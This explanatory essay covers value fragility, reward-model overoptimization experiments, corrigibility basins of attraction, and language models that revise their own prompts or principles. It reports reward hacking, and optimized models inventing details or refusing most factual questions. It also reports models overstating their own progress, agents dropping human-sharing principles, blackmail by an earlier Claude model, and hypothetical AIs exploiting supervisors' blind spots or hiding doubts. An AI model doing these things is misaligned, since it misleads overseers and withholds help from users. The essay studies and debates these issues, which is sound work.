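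Checking what models have learned also becomes harder as they improve. According to Lindsey, the recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes out its reasoning, people can look for signs that it gave the right answer for a bad reason, which might lead it to a different answer in another case. Without that reasoning, they can judge only the answer, unless they can read the network's internal activity.

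People often have no shared verdict on the outcomes that matter most to the debate over fragility. They agree that blackmail is wrong, and a model can learn this from many examples, but they disagree about whether a universe of blissful copies is better than a smaller and more varied one, or how much suffering a good future can contain. A model's answer to such a question might be the average of what people have written, the view of whichever character its training selected, or a guess that changes with the wording. Testing whether the answer agrees with human judgment can't show how far it is from the true values, and an agent powerful enough to build such a universe would need to get it right.

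## What happens when a learned value model is optimized hard

Researchers test what strong optimization does to a learned value model by training a system to get the highest scores it can from the model, then checking whether its output is any good. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this with summaries of Reddit posts. They asked people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a network to predict the choices, and trained a language model to write summaries that the network scored highly. People liked the summaries more after a little of this training but less after much more of it, and eventually the network's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

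A later version of the network did well on ordinary cases. When someone had edited a summary to improve it, the network scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and other people preferred it 84% of the time. But the network was biased towards long summaries. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the network scored the better version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. A bias like this does little harm until a system searches for the outputs that score highest.

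### A large model in place of people

Human judgments are too slow and expensive to collect at every stage of training, so nearly all studies of this problem use an artificial substitute, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes. The usual method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A large "gold" model stands in for the true values and compares many pairs of answers, and a smaller proxy model learns to predict its choices. The researchers then optimize a language model against the proxy alone and track the scores its answers get from the gold model.

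Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate reality, where human preferences are too complex for a proxy to capture fully.

### Measuring the pressure

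These experiments measure optimization pressure by how far the language model has moved from its starting point. For each answer the optimized model gives, they take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely optimization has made that answer, then average over answers. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats.

The simplest way to optimize against the proxy is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the starting model generates *n* answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The divergence is about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Like a quantilizer, this method limits how likely any answer can become, in this case to *n* times its probability under the starting model.

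Suppose a proxy ranks all possible answers, and each answer's true value is the fraction of answers ranked below it, except that the answers at the very top are worthless. The table gives the average true value of the answer the proxy picks.

| Answers sampled | Divergence (nats) | Top 1% worthless | Top 0.01% worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
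| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Making the worthless answers a hundred times rarer raises the peak value from 0.81 to 0.98 and moves the peak from about 10 samples to about 100. A smaller error therefore leads to a smaller loss only if the agent stops sampling in time, because with enough samples the value falls to zero in both cases.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this kind of selection mathematically. They conclude that as *n* grows, average true value either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, depending on whether higher scores mean better answers at the top and bottom of the proxy's ranking. If they do at both ends, more selection always raises true value. If they do only at the bottom, true value rises and then falls, as in the table. If they do only at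 the top, it falls and then rises, and if they do at neither end, any selection lowers it.

This conclusion holds if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. If good and bad answers alternate near the top of the ranking, the average can change direction several times, and an agent that stops at the first peak might miss a higher one.

### Rise, peak and fall

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-*n* sampling closely follows *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *α* measures how fast the score rises at first and *β* measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, the formula is *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

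For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, best-of-*n* sampling does best at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain disappears at *d* = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller *β*. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one did, which is mildly reassuring, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

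Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, because with such errors, true value would keep rising with the proxy score, as in the benign form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helped.

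In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), quality also rose and then fell as optimization continued, under both human and simulated preferences. The simulated judges reproduced the fall only when their verdicts varied, as people's do, so inconsistent human judgments may be part of the cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate proxy.

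### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If *K* is the divergence allowed and *M* is the number of comparisons, the gain grows roughly as the square root of *K* or of ln *M*, whichever is smaller.

Their model treats the true values of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve. In that case, moving *K* nats from the starting point can raise the average by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. The data impose a second limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and provide no information about any others. If only a fraction *p* of all answers suit a given question, the agent can make an informed choice among about 2*pM* of them. Together, these limits give:

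gain ≤ *σ*√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the true values.

Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and *p* is one in a thousand. The second limit then becomes the binding one at about 6.4 nats, or roughly 1,600 samples, and more optimization pressure can't raise the ceiling. Twice as much data would raise it by only about 5%, and doubling it would take over 200 million times as much data.

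To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 questions from a public collection, generated 600 answers to each and had the gold model compare the answers in pairs, for 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, then tested each on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers per question. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached with any number of samples.

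With the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80% for √*M* and 57% for *M*. But ln *M* explained 99.0%, and the two are hard to tell apart because ln *M* only doubles over the range tested. For the larger proxies, √(ln *M*) fitted significantly better than ln *M* when the gold model's choices contained no noise. The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

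These fits describe the height of the peak but don't show whether performance flattens or falls beyond it. In the theory, the ceiling on performance levels off, and an agent with the right proxy can stay at it. The proxy in the proof gives each answer its expected true value given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared gets an average score. However hard the agent searches, the answers it picks are worth what the proxy predicts on average, so searching harder never makes the expected result worse. Trained networks, by contrast, can give very high scores to unfamiliar answers, which would explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

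### Equally accurate proxies, different failures

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The gold score rose and then levelled off. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty. Theorems show that such a penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, but it seems to have worked here. Better proxies also helped. When the researchers used best-of-64 sampling instead, the share of the proxy's gain that reflected no real improvement fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

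The plateau hid large changes in behavior. Wang and colleagues used two equally accurate proxies, each of which predicted the gold model's choice in 79.8% of new comparisons. Language models trained against the first proxy learned to invent details, doing so at least 97% of the time when asked about studies, laws or towns that don't exist.

The systems trained against the second proxy learned to avoid answering, usually by explaining how to look the answer up. After this training, one of them left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21%, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. Yet its average gold score on the main test questions rose. This is strong evidence that average accuracy doesn't determine what an optimized system will do.

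### From texts to moral theories

In these experiments, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between the judgments used for training and what people want. A moral theory learned from human judgments could mispredict those judgments, and the judgments themselves could be wrong. The gold model and the proxy might also share mistakes that the gold score wouldn't reveal, since both are networks trained on similar text. For both reasons, the experiments may understate the loss from optimization.

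The outcomes in these experiments are also pieces of text that the proxy scores one at a time. A bad summary does little damage and doesn't change the judge, but an agent that shapes a society also shapes the people who evaluate its work. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models could not do.

Choosing the best of 8,192 answers applies very little optimization pressure compared with the amount at issue in the fragility argument. It is like getting 13 yes-or-no decisions right, because 2^13 is 8,192. An agent that made a thousand yes-or-no decisions equally well would exert about 692 nats of pressure. By the rule from Aouad and colleagues, supporting that much pressure would take at least 10^300 comparisons. Extending any of these curves that far is mostly guesswork, whether the curve levels off or keeps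 falling.

Divergence is an unreliable guide even at small values. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same gain, so a limit that is safe for one method may be unsafe for another. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model training on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% on 84 test questions before its divergence reached 0.01 nats.

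A defender of graceful degradation can reply that the enormous data requirement, like the minimum calculated by Marklund and colleagues, assumes that each outcome's value is independent of the others. A model that had learned the right moral principles could judge futures that nobody had compared. The proxies did generalize to new questions, which supports this reply, but the same language model wrote the answers in both training and testing. A model that had learned a slightly wrong principle would also apply it to every future it judged.

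Even if true value has a single peak, an agent needs a way to know when to stop optimizing. Khalaf and colleagues find the best stopping point from a sample of answers with known true scores. They suggest that a more expensive judge could provide these scores. This is practical for summaries and factual questions, but nobody has such scores for a choice between two possible civilizations.

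## Whether reflection and correction shrink errors or enlarge them

The calculations so far mostly keep the agent's proxy fixed. But agents and societies can notice and correct mistakes, so a nearly right theory might not stay wrong. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI from human feedback, makes an argument of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes and stay in control.

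Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent inherits a distorted version of human preferences, it passes the distortion on, and its successors may add to it. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Corrigible agents that start with different small errors should therefore all move towards the same place, and Christiano calls this range of starting points a basin of attraction. He compares their path to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a stumble does little harm.

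Christiano's argument depends on why the agent accepts correction. His agent follows the overseer's short-term preferences, such as that the AI turn off when someone presses the off button. He thinks an AI could predict these without a very accurate model of human values. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values is much less safe, since a slight difference in those values would make the two adversaries. Christiano grants that some small changes to a mind would still move it out of the basin of attraction, and that his argument isn't formal.

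### A simple model of correction

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose each round of reflection multiplies the error by *k* (no longer the optimization pressure) and adds new mistakes of size *d*:

next error = *k* × current error + *d*

With *k* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.01, the error settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05. An initial error of 0.5 falls to about 0.055 after 20 rounds, while an initial error of 0.01 rises towards 0.05. The long-run error therefore depends on the quality of the corrections, not the accuracy of the original theory. With *k* = 1.1 and *d* = 0, an error of 0.01 passes 1 within 50 rounds. A small error can also grow large when *k* is below 1, since with *k* = 0.99 and *d* = 0.01 it climbs towards 1.

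In a basin of attraction, *k* depends on the size of the error. Suppose *k* is 0.8 plus the current error, because an agent with worse values is also worse at judging corrections.

| New mistakes per round (*d*) | Correction works if the error starts below | Error then settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.009 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| More than 0.01 | No starting error is small enough | It keeps growing |

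In this example, the basin shrinks as the number of new mistakes per round increases, and eventually disappears. Christiano gives a reason to expect *k* to be below 1 near the right values, but nobody knows how wide the real basin is or how many new mistakes each round would add.

### When the overseer is also wrong

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), the computer engineer Wei Dai points out that the overseer may be mistaken too, and that an AI that learned the overseer's present values perfectly would inherit those mistakes. People and their AI would reach the true values together only if those values, as well as corrigibility, had a basin of attraction around them.

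Dai gives several reasons to doubt that reflection and correction shrink moral errors. People may give too much weight to a current ideology, take no interest in arguments against it, or admire those who express moral certainty. Many powerful people choose advisers who reinforce what they already believe. New technology also makes innocent mistakes easier, such as trying an experience that damages a person's judgment, or trusting a message that an AI has optimized to persuade.

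If there were a broad basin of attraction around the true values, Christiano's argument would no longer favor corrigibility in particular, because an AI that tried to learn human values directly could also start with a small error and converge on them.

One commenter suggests that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. The commenter argues that people are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of learning than about specific values, and that they can use good principles to find flaws in the principles themselves. This may be right, but only if people are careful about those principles. Dai generously estimated that the equivalent of three full-time researchers were studying such questions in relation to AI risk.

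### What makes corrections work

Mistakes in the standards for judging corrections are more dangerous than mistakes in first-order values. Suppose each round brings one sound proposal, which would cut the error by 10%, and one unsound proposal, which would raise it by 10%. A society that accepts 80% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones multiplies its error by an average *k* of 0.94 each round, so after 50 rounds the error has shrunk by about 95%. A society that accepts 40% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones has a *k* of 1.02, and its error nearly triples over the same period. Both societies might begin with the same mistake about animals, but if one of them regards concern for animals as a sign of poor judgment, it will reject the people most likely to correct that mistake.

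Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) observed something similar on a small scale in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They repeatedly told a language model with 7 billion parameters to make its answers less toxic, and its output stabilized within about six rounds on average. When they gave it immoral instructions instead, its internal activity settled into a toxic state just as reliably. An immoral instruction in the middle of a series of moral ones also had an immediate effect. Repeated correction led to a stable state in both cases, but the instruction determined which state it was.

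Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises general principles and judgments about cases until they no longer conflict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a formal version for language models and links it to greater accuracy. Removing contradictions should remove some mistakes, since two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. But someone who believes that only pleasure matters, and sees nothing wrong with a universe of blissful copies, already has consistent views. If those views are mistaken, the method gives no reason to change them.

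Correction also depends on whether evidence can reveal the mistake. If a government wrongly expects a policy to reduce poverty, the poverty figures may show the error. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, observes that societies became less cruel to many groups partly because members of those groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. The chickens that people slaughter, some 200 million a day, can't do this, and neither can people who never come into existence. Engineers could also design digital minds that enjoy servitude and so don't protest against it. For mistakes about these groups, *k* could stay close to 1 however long a society waits.

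Correction also has to happen before a decision becomes irreversible. With *k* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.01, a theory that starts with an error of 0.5 still has an error of 0.28 after three rounds. Seventeen more rounds would reduce the error to 0.055, but that would be too late for a permanent choice made after the third round.

Some of Dai's readers think corrigibility helps most here, because it makes people less likely to lock in a wrong guess. Dai disagrees, since an overseer with bad standards could use an obedient AI to make bad values permanent. If an AI had instead learned a model of human values, people could at least examine the model's standards and notice that they weren't safe.

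Another reader worries about a series of steps that each look reasonable to the people alive at the time. The AI shapes the society in which its future overseers grow up, and their corrections then shape the AI. After several generations, everyone could be content to have an electrode in the pleasure centre of their brain. No overseer would object, so by their own standard the error would be zero.

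### Flaws that testing doesn't reveal

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a different objection, using the example of an engineer who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. The engineer will soon fix the leaks and the poor handling. Once the ship passes every lake test, further testing there reveals nothing, but the ship still has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To make it safe, the engineer needs a theory of how storms differ from lakes.

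The essay compares an AI that developers test before it has much control with the same AI after it has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about its goals. Some flaws appear only under the later conditions. For example, an AI might have learned to do whatever an imagined supervisor would approve of. As it became more capable, it might learn the supervisor's blind spots, or stop consulting the supervisor on subjects it understood better. An honest AI could report the flaws it noticed, but it might be no better than its developers at predicting how it would change.

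In the model's terms, testing gives a low *k* for visible errors and a *k* of about 1 for hidden ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this description, since its training nearly ended blackmail but not misconduct in unfamiliar situations. But Anthropic did find that misconduct, and later models behaved better. The essay accepts that better tools would catch more problems, but concludes that this approach is almost certain to fail because it is easy to imagine many flaws that would pass every test. Imagining such flaws shows that they are possible, but the essay acknowledges that searching for them may make them seem more likely than they are.

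### Models that revise their own principles

Several recent experiments let language models change their own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation). Each model could write a new prompt, test it in conversations, and then either adopt it or stop. Across 54 runs, whether a model stopped on its own depended mostly on which model it was. The two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine, and was still making changes after 101 rounds in a run that Stroganov extended.

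The values in the prompts were fairly stable, with honesty, clarity and curiosity recurring in all six models. But many of the supposed improvements weren't real. Stroganov took questions from the models' own tests, generated new answers with the old and new prompts, and had the same model compare them without labels showing which prompt produced each answer. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

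| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o described one revision as a remarkable evolution when it had mostly swapped adjectives and headings. GPT-5.1 kept adopting longer prompts even though, by its own judgment, its answers were getting worse. Most of Claude Opus's wins came from its first revision. The samples are small, newer models may do better, and the experiment measured the quality of answers rather than moral accuracy. Still, a model can sincerely report progress, if "sincerely" applies to a model, even when its *k* is 1 or higher.

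Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements of values. Agents whose values favored bold changes did better on six tasks than agents with no stated values, while agents whose values favored caution did worse. When the agents could revise the statements, the best values got worse and the worst got better, so they converged towards the middle.

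Competition can also drive values in one direction. In *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang 2026), AI agents run farms that grow hops or barley. The agents trade to make beer and decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Each agent follows a short list of principles, which a language model revises after every round to make the farm more productive. One starting list tells agents to give humans at least half of the beer and to avoid rotten seeds.

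The principle about sharing disappeared quickly. Revisions weakened it or replaced it with advice about growth, and selfish farms expanded faster. If keeping all the beer doubles a farm's growth in each round, selfish farms that start as 1% of the population become a majority after seven rounds. So the same process could reduce errors about seeds while increasing errors about what the farms were for. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that AI agents learning from experience drifted in a similar way when breaking their original constraints earned higher rewards.

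Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline. A stricter rule, under which farms traded only with others that enforced the same rule, lasted longer but then collapsed more steeply, because its followers had few partners once they were a minority. The most durable principle was to share and to exclude others only when enough farms did the same. Chassang designed the simulation to put sharing at a disadvantage, so it can't show how likely such drift is elsewhere. It does show that correction depends on the purpose of the revisions, and that the values most likely to survive may differ from those people wanted to preserve.

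### Whether alignment training weakens reflection

In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), Dai argues that the training meant to make AIs safe could prevent them from becoming better philosophers than people and correcting people's errors and their own. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about this. But an AI with that uncertainty can't be sure that it ought to serve human values. If there are objective moral truths, for example, it may have a duty to follow them when they conflict with what people want.

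Training that rewards loyalty to people may therefore discourage the reasoning that leads to such doubts. The AI might become convinced that there are no objective moral truths, because that view fits best with certainty that serving people is right. It might express uncertainty about ethics in general but never about its own values, or it might learn to hide its doubts. Corrigibility has the same problem, because the AI would have to accept corrections from people it had good reason to think were wrong. If Dai is right, the training could reduce the first-order error while raising *k*.

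A reader replies that one AI needn't do everything. One system could do philosophical research without applying the results to itself, another could plan for people, and a third could follow instructions. This might avoid the conflict, although someone would still have to decide which philosophical results to act on. Dai is unsure how much weight to give the argument, and no experiment described here tests it directly.

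Better philosophy could also lead an AI away from human values. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, evolution shaped people's moral beliefs to help them survive and reproduce, so people should be much less confident that those beliefs are true. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments imply that human values should change drastically, and that a complete approach to alignment has to handle them. If an AI found one convincing, the people overseeing it would have trouble telling whether it was correcting a serious human error or abandoning everything people care about.

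A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* worries that if AIs surpassed people in most fields but remained poor at philosophy, it might be too late for people to halt AI development on their own. The commenter sees a narrow way out if the AIs recognize this weakness and its strategic importance, but doubts they would by default.

### Fragile values and divergent reflection

Carlsmith distinguishes value fragility from the claim that people who begin with slightly different preferences and convictions will still have somewhat different values after they reflect. The two claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other.

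If value is fragile but reflection converges, a wide range of people and AIs would eventually reach the same values, though acting on slightly different ones would be disastrous. A nearly right theory is then dangerous unless the agent reflects before doing anything permanent. If reflection diverges but value isn't fragile, people would never fully agree, but each would find the others' ideal futures almost as good as their own, so uncorrected errors would do little harm. If value is fragile and reflection also diverges, even close friends could each end up with ideals the other finds nearly worthless.

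MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue for fussy views, take this last possibility seriously. They compare moral reflection to people walking away from the same spot. After 10 metres they are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. People today have done little moral reflection, so their present agreement doesn't show that they would still agree after much more of it.

If nothing pulls the walkers back, *k* is 1 and each round moves them in a random direction. With typical steps of 0.01, the typical error is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 1 after 10,000. With the same steps and *k* = 0.8, the typical error never exceeds about 0.017. So the comparison is worrying only if facts and arguments don't steadily pull people towards the right view.

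MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the pull toward convergence is strong enough. If there are no objective moral truths, two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which kind of brain produces happiness most efficiently. They could also disagree about how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far to move from their original views. Shared human preferences seem too vague to settle such questions. If there are objective moral truths, aliens and AIs might converge on them as well as people. Either way, it is less plausible that humans would converge with one another while AIs with slightly different values would not.

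Past moral progress is only weak evidence that moral views tend towards the truth. People judge history by modern values, so it will look like progress to them whatever caused those values to change. Some trends also look bad according to particular moral theories. For example, if American women had continued to have at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, which a total utilitarian might consider much better.

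### Knowing what is right and doing it

Convergence on the right view helps only if people act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that few people want to do whatever turns out to be best, and that most care about particular things, such as their families or their country. These people would choose AI advisers who share those commitments, much as politicians now choose like-minded advisers. The correct view might also seem alien. A superintelligent adviser could have as much trouble explaining it as a modern person would have explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

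People might give more as they get richer, because they run out of good ways to spend money on themselves sooner than they run out of ways to help others. But MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, give away only about 6% of what that wealth could earn in a year. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

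### What trade can recover

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade between people who hold the right view and people who don't. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority were total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also create something both value, such as minds that are blissful and wise.

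Trade works less well between people who all want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Two groups that worship different gods may resemble each other more than either resembles a group of environmentalists, but they have less to trade with each other than with the environmentalists, because no act of worship satisfies both. So people with nearly identical moral theories might gain less from a bargain than people with very different ones.

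Threats could make the outcome worse than no trade at all. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless Bob gives her resources. On views that count bads separately from goods or give them great weight, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth, which leaves a large gap in the case for trade.

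MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5% to 10%. The estimate is a personal judgment and assumes that the target is narrow, but even the higher figure implies that reflection and trade would leave most of the possible value unrealized. Trade also requires several parties with something to offer. If a single agent with a slightly wrong theory controlled all the resources, people who saw its mistake would have nothing to bargain with.
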